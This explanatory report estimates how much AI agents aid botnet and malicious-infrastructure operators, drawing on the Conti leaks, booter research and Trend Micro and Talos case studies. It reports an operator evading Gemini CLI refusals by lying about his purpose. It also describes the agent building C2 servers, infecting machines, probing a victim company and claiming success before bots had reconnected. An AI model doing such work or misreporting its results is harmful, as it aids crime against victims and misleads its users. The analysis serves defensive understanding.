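# How much AI models help attackers run malicious cyber infrastructure

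## What does running malicious infrastructure involve, and what would count as uplift?

Malicious infrastructure is the servers, domains, proxies and hacked machines that attackers use for cybercrime and online espionage. A server is a computer that stays online to answer other computers, and a domain is the name they use to find it. A proxy passes traffic on so that it seems to come from the proxy. Ransomware gangs, spammers, spies and people who sell attacks on websites all need some mix of these, and they have to keep it working while police, hosting companies and security firms try to shut it down.

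Much of this infrastructure consists of botnets. A botnet is a group of hacked machines, or "bots", controlled by one operator, the person or group running the infrastructure. Malicious software (malware) on each bot receives the operator's instructions and sends back results through servers and channels known as command and control (C2). The bots can be office computers, home routers, webcams or television boxes, and their owners usually notice nothing. Operators use them to hide where traffic comes from, send spam, and launch distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood a website or network with traffic until it stops responding.

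Someone has to deploy, monitor, repair and replace this infrastructure. AI models can now write code, run commands on a server and read the resulting error messages, which covers a fair part of that work. How much the models help an attacker depends on how much of the work ordinary software already did and how many hours the attacker spends on the rest.

### Rented servers and other people's homes

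Operators generally rent their servers. An ordinary hosting company will rent to almost anyone who pays, but it closes accounts when it receives complaints. So-called bulletproof hosts attract customers by ignoring complaints.

Attackers also pay to route their traffic through home internet connections, because websites that block visitors from data centres often admit those who appear to be at home. Companies known as residential proxy services rent out these home addresses. In November 2026, Google and its partners dismantled XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android television boxes that supplied this trade (Krebs on Security, *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*, 2026). Google concluded that a Chinese manufacturer, Videostrong, had put the malware on the boxes itself. Videostrong then sold other criminals the right to load their own software onto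 them. Google expected the takedown to cut off more than 10 million additional devices that those criminals had reached by other routes.

Size figures like these deserve some suspicion. In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets made up mostly of video recorders, webcams and routers. Together, the botnets had hijacked more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Akamai, an internet company that helped with the operation, estimated that two of the four, Aisuru and Kimwolf, alone had between 1 million and 4 million.

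The numbers for Sality, a botnet that American and European authorities and the security company CrowdStrike dismantled on 31 August 2026, differ even more. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, reported a total of more than 11 million infected devices. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) describes the 11 million as internet addresses, and one machine can use many addresses over the years. It puts the peak at up to one million machines. The headline of TechRadar's *A botnet running for 23 years with over 15,000 endpoints* gives the smallest number, which is probably the closest to what the operator controlled at the end.

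A botnet's size is also a poor measure of the work needed to run it, because a million bots running the same malware can receive the same command at the same moment. The workload depends on the number of servers and domains behind the bots, the variety of machines, and how quickly the botnet loses bots, servers and domains.

### The operator's jobs

*Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the daily work. It draws on eleven interviews with people who ran booters, which are websites that sell DDoS attacks, and on an archive of posts from underground forums. The paper and the leaked records of ransomware crews together show these recurring jobs: obtaining servers and domains, deploying software on them, tracking which hacked machines respond, giving those machines tasks, finding faults, replacing what is lost, and staying hidden throughout.

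Operators have to rent servers in ways that do not lead back to the operator, and pay the bills on time. The largest booters run dozens of servers, and their operators must configure and secure each one because rivals attack each other's systems. Operators also install control software on the rented servers and get malware onto other people's machines through spam, websites that infect visitors, or wide scans for devices with weak passwords.

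Operators track and task their bots mostly through a control panel, a web page that lists the bots, shows which have reported in recently and sends them commands or new software. The number of bots keeps falling because owners restart their devices, clean them or throw them away. When it falls too far, the operator has to infect more devices, which requires malware that antivirus products do not yet recognise.

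Diagnosing faults seems to be the least routine job. A bot may go quiet because the infected computer's owner is on holiday and has switched it off. Antivirus software may have removed the malware, the hosting company may have suspended the C2 server, a domain may have lapsed, or the operator's latest update may contain a bug. The panel shows the same blank line in every case, but each needs a different remedy.

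Every other part of the work also involves avoiding detection. A manager at the ransomware group Conti told a new tester that Microsoft updated the detection data for Windows' built-in antivirus about every four hours, so the team had to recheck its malware about that often (Krebs on Security, 2022). The manager described the work as monotonous but not difficult.

### Central, tiered and peer-to-peer control

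How much upkeep a botnet needs depends partly on how the operator has wired it together.

In a centralised botnet, every bot contacts one server or a handful of them. This design is simple to build. The operator sees all the bots in one place, commands arrive at once, and faults are comparatively easy to trace. But anyone who takes over the server or its domain can control the botnet. Operators can also lose bots by accident. In September 2020, a Conti employee told the group's leader that somebody had forgotten to pay for a domain, and that the group had probably lost the bots that depended on it.

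A tiered design puts relays between the bots and the server where the operator works. Bots connect to an outer layer of cheap or hacked machines, which pass messages inward, sometimes through another layer. An investigator who takes apart a bot finds only the address of a relay, and the operator can abandon that relay and carry on. The drawback is that the operator has more machines to rent, configure and watch, and each layer is one more place to check when something breaks.

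Peer-to-peer botnets have no central server. Each bot keeps a list of other bots and gets its instructions from them, so the operator can send a new command to a few machines and let it spread. Europol, the EU's police agency, considers such networks harder to dismantle because there is no single point to shut down, and the Sality botnet lasted 23 years on this design. But the operator sees less of the network and controls it more slowly, and the peer lists are open to attack. Kapko describes how CrowdStrike attacked Sality's lists and made the network permanently cut off its own infected machines, so the operator could no longer see them.

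Operators can mix the designs. TrickBot, malware that Conti relied on, used central servers but had a fallback channel for bots that could not reach any of them, according to Krebs on Security.

If the main drawback of a resilient design is the upkeep it requires, AI could make resilience more practical by reducing that work. An operator with an AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks by running commands and using tools, might work the same hours as before but end up with infrastructure that is harder to take down. This is an inference from the trade-off, and no one has measured it in the botnets above.

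### What was automated before AI

Much of the work was already automated. A botnet's control panel lets one person send an instruction to a million machines with a click. On a booter's website, the customer pays, enters a target and starts the attack without the operator's involvement. The U.S. Justice Department alleges that the Aisuru botnet alone issued more than 200,000 attack commands, which makes sense only if customers and software issued most of them.

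Criminals could then rent what they had previously needed to own. Collier and colleagues trace the change through Zeus, a program for stealing from online bank accounts that appeared in 2007. At first criminals bought a copy for several thousand dollars and had to adapt it to each bank themselves, or buy the adaptations. After somebody leaked the source code, sellers could no longer make money from copies, so they began charging monthly fees to configure and maintain Zeus for customers. Botnets also became available to rent. One forum customer wrote that a seller had set him up with a working botnet in a few minutes and that he was now mining about $40 of cryptocurrency a day with it. Praise for a seller on a criminal forum is poor evidence about earnings, but the setup time is plausible. *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, the Cambridge group's later summary of the research on Light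 Blue Touchpaper, concludes that rented services have brought the skill barrier close to zero.

Booters lowered the skill barrier for customers, but somebody still had to run the service, and the same research describes that work as dull and manual. The scarce skill was what people in the trade called server management: buying and administering servers, avoiding bans by hosting companies, and moving everything elsewhere after a ban. Few competent people would do it, and when one left, the booter could quickly lose its reputation and then its customers. Many operators avoided the problem by reselling somebody else's capacity, and one told the interviewers that 70% of his attack power came from other sites.

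Collier and colleagues give two reasons why nobody had automated this part. First, many groups could buy technology but lacked the skill to fit it into their own routines. Second, the services depended on legitimate companies, such as hosts and payment firms, which kept kicking them off, so the work consisted largely of reacting to other people's decisions. Both reasons are relevant to AI agents, which can write the glue code that a low-skilled group could not and respond to situations that no script was written to handle.

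The evidence is strongest for small DDoS businesses, whose operators were willing to talk, and thinner for ransomware gangs and state hackers. More recent work points the same way. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, argue that most cybercrime runs on ready-made code and services, and that a main barrier to growth is automating the "boring" logistics of administration, customer management and getting the money out. That would leave AI plenty to do. But they also point out that an AI tool may cost more than an old script that already works, which would leave it much less. (Two of the three also wrote the earlier paper, so the agreement between the two is not independent.)

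### Conti's payroll

The internal chats of Conti, one of the biggest ransomware groups, are a better record of a large operation than interviews are. Conti was a business that broke into organisations, encrypted their files and charged for the key. In February 2022, after the group declared its support for Russia's government, a Ukrainian security researcher leaked the chats. One server alone held more than 168,000 messages, from June 2020 to February 2022. ChatGPT came out that November, so the chats show what this kind of work took before chatbots could help with it.

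Running the operation took a lot of people. A manager known as Mango reported 62 employees on 18 July 2021 and 87 on salary by 30 July. *Money Over Morals* (2023), an academic study of the leak, reproduces a budget that Mango sent to the group's leader: 52 people in the "main team" at $97,447 a month, 16 reverse engineers at $23,347, 6 researchers at $12,500, 4 people gathering intelligence on targets at $9,000, and a new team of 3 at $4,000. That makes 81 people for $146,294 a month, or about $1,800 each. This is consistent with Krebs on Security's report that most employees earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month, though Mango claimed that some coders made $5,000 to $10,000.

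Mango's list seems to cover only one part of the group. *Money Over Morals* also traced the Bitcoin addresses that staff had posted in the chats and found that $21.9 million went to addresses used for salaries. That averages about $1.1 million a month over the twenty months of the leak, roughly seven times Mango's monthly payroll. Either Mango ran a small part of Conti or some of the wallets also received other money.

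Salaries made up about 70% of Conti's $31.2 million in traced expenses, and reimbursements to staff for tools and services made up about 12%. Most of the rest went to addresses used for both purposes. The tracing is incomplete because it starts from addresses that happened to come up in conversation, but it would have to be very wrong to overturn the finding that Conti spent mostly on people and comparatively little on tools and services.

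It is harder to tell how many of those people looked after infrastructure. Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech Start-Up* (2022) identifies a group of system administrators who installed control panels, maintained servers, set up proxies, registered domains and managed accounts. But coders maintained the panels and the C2 software, and testers and "crypters", who disguised malware from antivirus products, worked on avoiding detection. Mango's budget groups many of these roles together. Krebs on Security describes dozens of people testing, maintaining and extending the infrastructure. They worked staggered five-day weeks so that someone was always available to handle technical problems, and turnover was high.

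Despite its large staff, Conti often forgot to pay its bills. Several times a week, someone in its chats asked for money for overdue servers and domains. In November 2021, one employee reported that the group had run out of bitcoin and still had to pay for four new servers, three VPN subscriptions and 22 renewals. The amount he mentioned was $960. Check Point Research found that managers once fined the person responsible for such deposits $100 for missing one. Krebs on Security concludes that Conti lost control of countless bots, each a possible source of ransom, through simple oversights like these.

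It is tempting to read this as a perfect opening for an AI agent. A calendar reminder would also have done it.

### Uplift is a comparison

Uplift is what an attacker achieves with AI beyond what the same attacker would achieve with the best other tools available, such as control panels, rented botnets, old scripts and calendar reminders. Uplift can be slight even when the result is striking. For example, an unskilled person might set up a working botnet with an AI model's help when they could have rented a better one that afternoon for a small sum.

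AI companies use "uplift" in much this sense. According to a comparison of company policies by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the test in Amazon's safety policy is whether a model gives material uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools". The Forum concedes that several policies depend on whether uplift is "significant" but that nobody has settled what that means, so each company has to use its own judgement.

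Uplift depends on which tools a particular attacker can get, as well as on which tools exist. Botnets can be rented, but the forums where they are sold are full of swindlers, and a buyer needs money, some idea of whom to trust, and a willingness to leave traces with a seller whom the police may soon arrest. For a newcomer with no contacts, the best available tool may be much worse than the best on the market, and the uplift from AI correspondingly larger. Much disagreement about whether AI helps attackers arises because some people compare it with the best tools on the market and others with the tools a particular attacker can get.

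*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), which sets out how Google DeepMind tests its models, also distinguishes two kinds of uplift. Capability uplift lets people do something they couldn't do before. Throughput uplift lets them do what they could already do, but faster, more cheaply or against more targets. The same help can be either, depending on who gets it. If a model configures a C2 server in ten minutes, someone who has never administered a server gains a new capability, while someone who has done it fifty times saves an afternoon.

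### What the saved hours are worth

Throughput uplift has a ceiling, set by the share of time an attacker spends on infrastructure. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that an attacker works 40 hours a week, 10 of them on infrastructure and 30 on everything else, such as choosing victims, breaking in, negotiating and laundering the proceeds. If AI cuts the infrastructure work from 10 hours to 1, the same output takes 31 hours, so a 40-hour week yields 40/31, or about 1.29 times as much. Even if AI cut the infrastructure work to zero, the same output would still take 30 hours, so a 40-hour week could yield at most 40/30, or about 1.33 times as much.

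In general, if infrastructure takes a share $s$ of working time and AI makes that part $k$ times faster, total output rises by a factor of at most

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}.$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the engineer Gene Amdahl, who applied the same reasoning to speeding up one part of a computation. Here, the share of the work that AI speeds up usually matters more than how much faster AI makes it.

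| Share of time spent on infrastructure | Gain if AI makes it ten times faster | Gain if it takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 25% | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 10.00 |

One of the upper rows may apply to a crew that extorts large companies, but the Conti chats are not enough to settle this. A lower row surely applies to people who sell infrastructure as a service. Collier and colleagues found that their interviewees spent most of their time on maintenance and support, which puts the share above one half, although that figure includes answering customers' complaints.

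These are upper limits. They assume that the attacker puts every saved hour back into work, spends no time checking the AI's output, and never runs short of anything besides time. The last assumption is doubtful for the entries at the bottom of the table. Hughes and colleagues note that botnet operators compete for the same infected machines and the same customers, so a tenfold increase in administrative capacity would not increase their business tenfold.

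At Conti's usual wages, hiring an administrator for ten hours a week would have cost roughly $250 to $500 a month. An attacker who can recruit should value the AI's help at about that amount, minus the cost of the AI. Some recruits burn out, though, and one may leak the group's chats.

### When the calculation understates the gain

The formula is a ratio of two amounts of output, so it can't be used for attackers who would produce nothing without help. An example is a lone attacker who can write a convincing phishing email but has never managed to keep a server running. If a model enables this person to run one, that is capability uplift. Assessing it requires knowing how many such people there are and whether a rented service would have let them do the same.

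Other cases are less extreme. The calculation treats hours as interchangeable, but in a group with specialised roles they are not. If the hackers are stuck waiting because the only competent server manager has quit, filling that gap is worth far more than its share of the total hours. Similarly, paying for a domain takes a few minutes, but failing to do it could lose the group thousands of bots.

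Servers can also fail while the operator is asleep. A person working 40 of the week's 168 hours is away for more than three quarters of the time, and constant cover takes at least four people. Conti could pay for that many staff. For a lone operator, an agent that detects and replaces a dead server at four in the morning adds hours of cover that nobody was working before. The formula doesn't count those hours, because the agent saves the operator no work. Ordinary monitoring scripts can already restart a crashed program, so the AI's own contribution is limited to handling faults that a script's author did not foresee.

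Finally, a weekly figure doesn't measure how long operators stay in business. Collier and colleagues came to think that boredom was one of the main limits on people's involvement in this work. One former booter provider described losing all motivation after almost a year of scanning and filtering every few hours. A member of another channel had built up a botnet, got bored and deleted it. If software takes over the tedious work, some operators who would have quit may continue for years longer, even if their weekly output doesn't increase.

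## What did AI do in the best-documented case of a botnet run through an AI agent?

The best-documented case involves eight computers in a dental clinic. In May 2026, researchers at TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, came across infrastructure that a Russian-speaking fraudster had left exposed, along with the full contents of his working environment. These evidently included session logs showing what he had asked an AI agent to do and what it did. Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* (July 2026) draws on about 200 of these logs, from 19 March to 21 April.

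The agent was Gemini CLI, a Google program that lets the Gemini model run commands on a user's computer. Trend Micro calls the operator "bandcampro", after his name on the messaging app Telegram. Trend Micro's earlier report on him, *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona*, rates him as low-skilled. For five years he had run a Telegram channel aimed at American conspiracy theorists. He used the channel, which had about 17,000 subscribers, to find victims for cryptocurrency fraud. Besides using Gemini to run the botnet, he used it to guess website administrators' passwords and to plan a telephone scam against elderly people in the United States and Canada.

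The bandcampro logs give the closest view so far of what an AI agent does for a botnet's operator from day to day. Cisco Talos has collected AI session logs from other attackers, and ThreatDown's *CARBONATO* (2026) describes a later botnet built around an AI agent.

### Who did which job

The operator typed instructions in Russian, and the agent carried them out. According to Trend Micro, the agent wrote the C2 server's software, installed it on a rented server and configured it. It also set up tunnels through Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for websites, so the clinic's computers could reach the server. When connections failed, the agent looked for the cause.

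The agent also handled the botnet's daily operation, and the operator never typed a command into the C2 console himself. When he asked which machines were online, the agent queried the server's list and reported back. When he asked what was on the doctor's computer, it sent that machine an instruction to list its files. Some of his requests were vaguer. He asked what interesting files the front-desk computer had, and the agent worked out which commands to send. When he wanted to infect another machine, the agent generated the command. It also suggested a use for an idle bot.

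The agent did most of the recurring jobs of running a botnet. In tracking the bots and giving them tasks, it mainly let the operator use a sentence in Russian instead of a click in a control panel. It helped more by writing and deploying the server, diagnosing faults, and turning vague requests into specific commands.

The operator made the decisions. He chose the victims and what to look for, and he decided to replace his old setup after firewalls and antivirus software began blocking its tunnels. He also carried out one step of the repair described below. Trend Micro doesn't explain in either of its reports how he got into the clinic's computers, so it is unclear how much the agent contributed to the break-in. Neither he nor the agent put much work into hiding the malware, and Trend Micro found no obfuscation, packing or evasion techniques in its code.

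### The move on 23 March

The "six minutes" in Trend Micro's title refers to the operator's move of his botnet to a new C2 server on the afternoon of 23 March. Before the move, the agent had summarised the old setup for him in a two-page file in plain English, and a six-step migration guide was ready for the agent to follow. Trend Micro does not report how long this preparation took.

At 12:42 UTC the operator told the agent to study the migration. It read the guide, unpacked an archive of server code, corrected a faulty file path, started the server and brought up the tunnel. Along the way, the server that delivered the malware returned an error, and then Cloudflare's filter blocked the requests. The agent fixed both problems without help. At 12:48 the new server was running, and Gemini reported success.

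No bots had connected to the new server. The operator was on a break and seems to have learned this only when he came back at 14:20. At 15:12 the agent worked out that the bots were missing because the old server was still running and Cloudflare was splitting the traffic between the two. The agent told the operator to shut down the old server, and he did. The agent then restarted the new server and its tunnel, and at 15:22 it confirmed that every bot was back.

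| Interval | Length | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 12:42 to 12:48 | 6 minutes | From the instruction to a running server |
| 12:48 to 14:20 | 1 hour 32 minutes | The gap before the operator returned and learned that no bots had connected |
| 14:20 to 15:12 | 52 minutes | From learning of the fault to finding its cause |
| 15:12 to 15:22 | 10 minutes | From finding the cause to confirming that all the bots were back |
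| 12:42 to 15:22 | 2 hours 40 minutes | From the instruction to a working botnet |

According to Trend Micro's timeline, debugging after the migration took 62 minutes, from when the operator learned of the fault to when it was fixed. The ten minutes that Trend Micro reports for the debugging cover only the repair.

The agent needed six minutes to get prepared software running on a new machine. It took 2 hours 40 minutes for the operator to have a working botnet again. Excluding his break, the move took 68 minutes, which is the best available estimate of how long he and the agent worked on it, though he may have spent part of that time doing something else.

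The longest delay had occurred because the migration left two servers attached to the same tunnel. The agent had also declared success before any bot had connected. A simple script that counted connected machines would have detected the problem within a minute.

The agent did not usefully fill in for the operator while he was away from the keyboard. It failed to do so again that night, when he slept for about nine hours and woke to find that a program he had built with Gemini had been posting to his Telegram channel every 20 minutes. The posts were supposed to come from an American patriot, but some contained Russian slang.

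Trend Micro's two reports differ on who did the debugging that afternoon. In May, the company wrote that the operator and Gemini "debugged together", but in July it wrote that the operator did none of the debugging. These statements can both be true, because the July remark ends a passage about the first six minutes and doesn't describe the whole afternoon.

The May report also shows how the move fitted into the operator's day. He worked for about 15 and a half hours, and the C2 server took up 2 hours 40 minutes of that, or about a sixth. He spent the rest on such things as testing access keys for Gemini that he had probably stolen, setting up mail tools and a proxy, and building the program that posted to his channel. Even on the day he rebuilt his botnet, most of his time went elsewhere. (Without the agent the botnet would presumably have taken a larger share, so a sixth is not the figure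 to put into Amdahl's law.)

### A refusal and a lost task

The operator had got past many of Gemini's refusals by lying about his purpose, and the program reloaded the lie at the start of every session. In May, Trend Micro described the model's safeguards as completely off. The July report shows that they were not. In one session the operator asked whether the agent could build an "agent-bomb", a program that would scan a network and infect as many machines as possible. Gemini refused to make one even for a test system and called the idea "crossing the line". (The English is a machine translation from Russian, according to Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure*.)

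This request could have enlarged the botnet more than any other that Trend Micro describes. The agent had produced a command for infecting one machine, so the self-spreading seems to have triggered the refusal, rather than the infection itself.

When the operator could not get round a refusal, he gave up and moved to another task. On other occasions the agent refused a task but suggested how he could do it by hand. The Hacker News' *Russian-Speaking Hacker Uses Google Gemini CLI to Control Botnet* (2026) reports that the agent made such suggestions while refusing the agent-bomb, but Trend Micro places them on "multiple other occasions". A refusal with a workaround delays the attacker a little, while a flat refusal may end the attempt. Trend Micro doesn't count either kind of refusal, so the logs, as published, don't show how often the safeguards held.

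The agent also failed at a task it did not refuse. The operator gave it the contents of a victim's password manager. The agent worked out which company the victim had access to, found a way to use the company's remote-access system, and located an internal administration panel. Then the session outgrew the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, and the agent lost track of what it was doing. Trend Micro writes that this was the only reason the attempt failed, but that is hard to know because the operator never got far enough to meet any later obstacles.

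The lost task was unrelated to the botnet, but a difference between the two jobs may explain the results. For the server move, the agent had a short written guide, and a fresh session could pick up the work by reading a few pages. An agent exploring an unfamiliar company has no such guide, and its findings keep accumulating. Agents with limited memory may therefore be better at maintaining infrastructure than at open-ended break-ins, though one failure is weak evidence for that.

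### How Trend Micro counted

Trend Micro reports that the AI produced 89% of the text in the logs over the month and the operator produced 11%. It also credits the AI with 80% of the architectural design, 100% of the coding and command execution, and 90% of the diagnosis and debugging. It does not explain how it arrived at any of these numbers.

Trend Micro's figures for the text should be the easiest to check, but they don't quite agree. It attributes 89% of the text to the AI and 11% to the operator, a ratio of about 8 to 1. It also says the AI wrote twelve times as many words as the operator, which would make the split about 92 to 8. Both could be right if Trend Micro measured the first split by file size and the operator's words took up about one and a half times as much space as the AI's. That is possible because he wrote in Russian, and a Cyrillic letter usually takes up twice as much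 storage as a Latin one, but this is only a guess.

The amount of text is a poor measure of work, whatever unit it is counted in, because someone who asks an agent for a program may type one line and get two hundred back. The July report's subtitle presents the 11% as a share of "the work" in the six-minute migration, but the figure comes from a month of logs on everything the operator did.

The 80% and 90% figures are harder to interpret. Calculating them requires deciding what counts as one design decision or one diagnosis, and who made it. If the operator notices that his tunnels no longer work and the agent proposes a different arrangement, it isn't obvious how to divide the credit. The figures are round, so they are probably impressions the researchers formed from reading the logs rather than measurements, though they may well be right. The debugging share is also biased, because the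 agent gets credit for solving problems it created, such as the two servers competing for traffic.

The claim that the AI did 100% of the coding and command execution is more straightforward, since a single command typed by the operator would disprove it. But a Gemini CLI log records only what happened in Gemini CLI. The operator shut down the old server himself, presumably outside Gemini CLI. At most, the 100% figure means that he did no coding and ran no commands that the researchers could see.

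Trend Micro also counted 59 suggestions that the agent made without being asked. The start of its July report doesn't specify the period they cover, while the end attributes all 59 to the migration session alone. The end also describes them as "suggestions or enhancements", which combines ideas with changes that the agent actually made. If they all came between 12:42 and 15:22, the agent made one about every 70 seconds, excluding the operator's break. That would be a lot, though a single reply can contain several. If they came from the whole month, the agent made about one for every three or four sessions, which is unremarkable for software that often ends an answer by offering to do more.

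The percentages all come from Trend Micro's reading of the logs. The Hacker News and Help Net Security both repeated them without asking how the company had counted.

### One day of a developer's time

Trend Micro argues that AI helped the attacker a lot. It says that before AI, an operation like this required hiring someone with years of specialised experience, but now the knowledge fits in a file that a non-technical criminal can use. The instructions for the whole C2 operation fit in three text files totalling about 5 KB, and Trend Micro expects such files to spread through forums and make takedowns less effective. But it also says that the code was simple and that an experienced developer could have written it within a day.

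Both statements can be true. Together they imply that the agent's coding saved the operator at most one day's pay for a skilled person. That was roughly $50 to $100 at Conti's usual wages, or about $500 for the best-paid coders one of its managers described.

The ratio of the developer's day to the agent's time doesn't mean much, because the day is an upper limit on the time needed to write the code, while the agent was moving a server whose code largely existed already. Assuming an eight-hour day, the ratio is 80 for the agent's six minutes and 3 for the full 2 hours 40 minutes.

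One day's wages is also too low an estimate of the agent's value because the operator would have had to find and trust a developer. A developer hired for a day would have been gone by the time the tunnels stopped working or the bots failed to reconnect. The agent was available all month, whenever the operator sat down to work. Collier and colleagues found that reliable server managers are scarce. The month of maintenance, rather than the speed of the migration, is therefore the best argument for substantial uplift in this case.

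Many attackers would neither write a C2 server nor hire someone to write one, because good ones already exist. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2026* (2026) counted 14,952 botnet C2 servers in those six months, 30% fewer than before. The most common software was Sliver, which had overtaken Cobalt Strike. Security professionals use both frameworks to simulate attacks, and Sliver is free. Both list the hacked machines and pass instructions to them, as bandcampro's agent did. Bandcampro had also used a ready-made tool himself in September 2025, when he sent his subscribers a commercial remote-support program disguised as a cryptocurrency wallet. It gave him control of the computers of those who installed it.

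We should therefore compare this operator using Gemini with the same operator using Sliver, its documentation and perhaps some paid help, but nobody has done so. Sliver also needs someone to install it and repair it when it breaks, and a low-skilled person might well have given up. But the operator already had a working C2 server on the morning of 23 March, and the logs begin only four days earlier, so they may not show who built it or how long that took. The agent mostly saved him time if he built the server himself, but it may have given him a capability he would otherwise have lacked if an earlier Gemini session built it.

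The botnet was also unusually easy to run, because all eight computers were in one clinic and one server controlled them. The operator did not have to manage thousands of different devices that dropped out every day, or defend dozens of servers against rivals. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether an AI agent could manage a large botnet.

Trend Micro sells security software, and both reports end by promoting its products, so the times and events it recorded deserve more weight than its conclusions. This commercial interest isn't a reason to distrust the logs, and the company did publish the timeline that undercuts its own headline. Bandcampro is an odd example to support its conclusion that a successful criminal business "no longer depends on skill and experience". By Trend Micro's count in May, he had cracked 29 website administrators' accounts, got into at least one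 company and emptied at least one victim's cryptocurrency wallet, but his financial gains appeared to be limited.

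## How far does the help depend on the operator's own skill?

Bandcampro was one low-skilled man with eight hacked computers, so his logs can't show whether a more skilled operator would have got more out of the same agent. A study published in August 2026 by Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, allows some comparison because it covers attackers ranging from beginners to experts. It concludes that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what AI can do for them. This seems to conflict with *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which came out two months earlier. That paper analysed accounts banned by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and found that technical skill was only weakly related to how much risk an account posed.

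The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Talos looked mainly at what attackers achieved, while Anthropic scored how worrying their use of the model was.

### How researchers get hold of the logs

Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI keep session logs on the computer where they run. Many users also write standing instructions for the agent in files on the same computer. Anyone who can read the computer's files can read both.

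Talos found its material after attackers accidentally exposed it online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Other researchers have relied on similar mistakes. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes an attacker who kept his AI-written attack plans on the same publicly accessible server as his tools. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an attacker who copied his agents onto someone else's server. The owner noticed, downloaded the attacker's whole working directory and gave it to researchers at OALABS, a malware analysis group.

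An operator who runs the agent on a private machine and deletes the logs leaves nothing for researchers to find, so these studies over-represent careless operators. Carelessness and lack of skill probably go together, so the average operator who uses AI may be more skilled than those in the studies.

The skilled end of Talos's sample includes people who hunt for software flaws, some of whom appear to be legitimate researchers working for rewards. Legitimate researchers have less reason than criminals to hide their files, and Talos could not always tell the two apart. Some of the differences it reports between experts and beginners may therefore be differences between honest professionals and amateur criminals. Talos also doesn't report how many attackers' files it collected, and it picked its cases to show variety, so they are useful as examples of what can happen but can't establish how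 often it does.

### Two thousand televisions

One operator wanted software for DDoS attacks and gave the model an innocent reason for needing it. After some back and forth, the model wrote the software. The operator's questions showed little understanding of how it worked, and they soon complained that bots weren't connecting properly and that the program was too large for the server. The bots turned out to be Android televisions, and the operator seemed to control nearly 2,000 of them.

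As more bots connected, the model began to object, and it continued even when the operator insisted that the televisions were the operator's own virtual machines (simulated computers). Most attackers in the study met less resistance. The model had delivered the basic tool before it began objecting, so its objections mainly hindered maintenance. A competent programmer could have done that work alone, but this operator had to persuade the model to get anything fixed.

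Talos does not report any attack launched with the tool or explain how the televisions became infected. If the operator already controlled them, as Talos suspects, the AI may have contributed only the attack software. That would be of little use to someone who just wants to knock a website offline, since a booter service will do it for a small fee, but it would be more useful to someone who already has 2,000 hacked televisions and lacks the software to attack with them.

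### A mining fleet that kept shrinking

Another operator, who wrote in Turkish, used other people's computers to mine the cryptocurrency Monero. They got in through file-sharing programs that their owners had left open to the internet with weak or default passwords. The recovered files list 814 machines accessible through one program and 68 through another. At its peak, the operation had 582 connected miners, and payment records confirm that it earned money.

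If those lists cover the same period, the operator never had more than about two thirds of the 882 machines working at once. Much of the operator's later effort went into recovering machines that had dropped out, using a growing collection of scripts to find them, log back in and restart the miner. The operator also tried to make the machines check on the miner themselves every 15 minutes, but this worked on relatively few of them.

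The conversations that Talos recovered don't connect AI to building or deploying the mining tools, although AI was present throughout the operator's servers and an AI agent ought to be most useful for the kind of upkeep the mining fleet needed. In them, the operator gives the model server passwords and asks it to inspect services, repair logins, schedule jobs and test changes. Talos infers that AI helped make up for the operator's uneven programming skills, which may well be true of that work, but the logs provide no basis for estimating how much AI helped with the mining fleet.

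The operator had three servers with an AI on each, and asked whether one AI could direct the others. Later they proposed an AI that would stay on permanently, assign work to other instances and take orders through Telegram. They also proposed running four in parallel, with one solving problems while the others researched, developed and wrote. Talos found no evidence that the system ever became operational, so judging this attacker by their requests would overstate what they are known to have built.

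### A mail platform with invalid signatures

The AI's role is much clearer in the case of a bulk-mail operator, whose five recorded sessions cover building and running a large platform. The operator planned to send an innocuous-looking notice to old addresses, record which ones accepted it, and use those for later campaigns. The project was designed for tens of millions of records, and some of the lists appear to have come from unrelated companies. The operator often gave only the desired outcome, and the AI inspected the server, chose a method, made the changes and checked the result.

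It assembled a working collection of mail software, databases and dashboards, but the mail failed a basic test of authenticity. Large email providers check messages for a digital signature called DKIM, which shows that the domain named in the signature authorised the message. According to Google's statistics, the platform's pass rate was 0.0% throughout the period the logs cover. Gmail eventually began limiting how much of the mail it accepted, citing the failed signatures.

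The platform also queued far more mail than it could deliver, and a memory leak crashed one of the dashboards. One report showed 2,050 messages sent and 2,050 delivered, which is hard to believe for a list of old addresses. The operator knew the mail business well enough to distrust such numbers and told the AI to investigate. Talos found that the AI spent a substantial share of the sessions on faults its own earlier changes had introduced. At one point the operator asked it to reconstruct who had changed what, and when.

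Talos still judges that AI greatly extended this operator's reach, which seems fair. Without AI, the operator would probably have had no platform to repair, unless they had hired a programmer. A commercial mailing service would have been easier to use, but it would probably have closed the account once complaints came in.

### Talos's conclusion about skill

Talos concludes that unsophisticated attackers can use AI to build things that technically work but can't do much to improve or update them. Sophisticated attackers used AI to build effective systems for breaking into networks, or to find many previously unknown software flaws.

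The television case fits this well. The other two fit less clearly, partly because Talos rates skill at running an operation separately from skill at programming.

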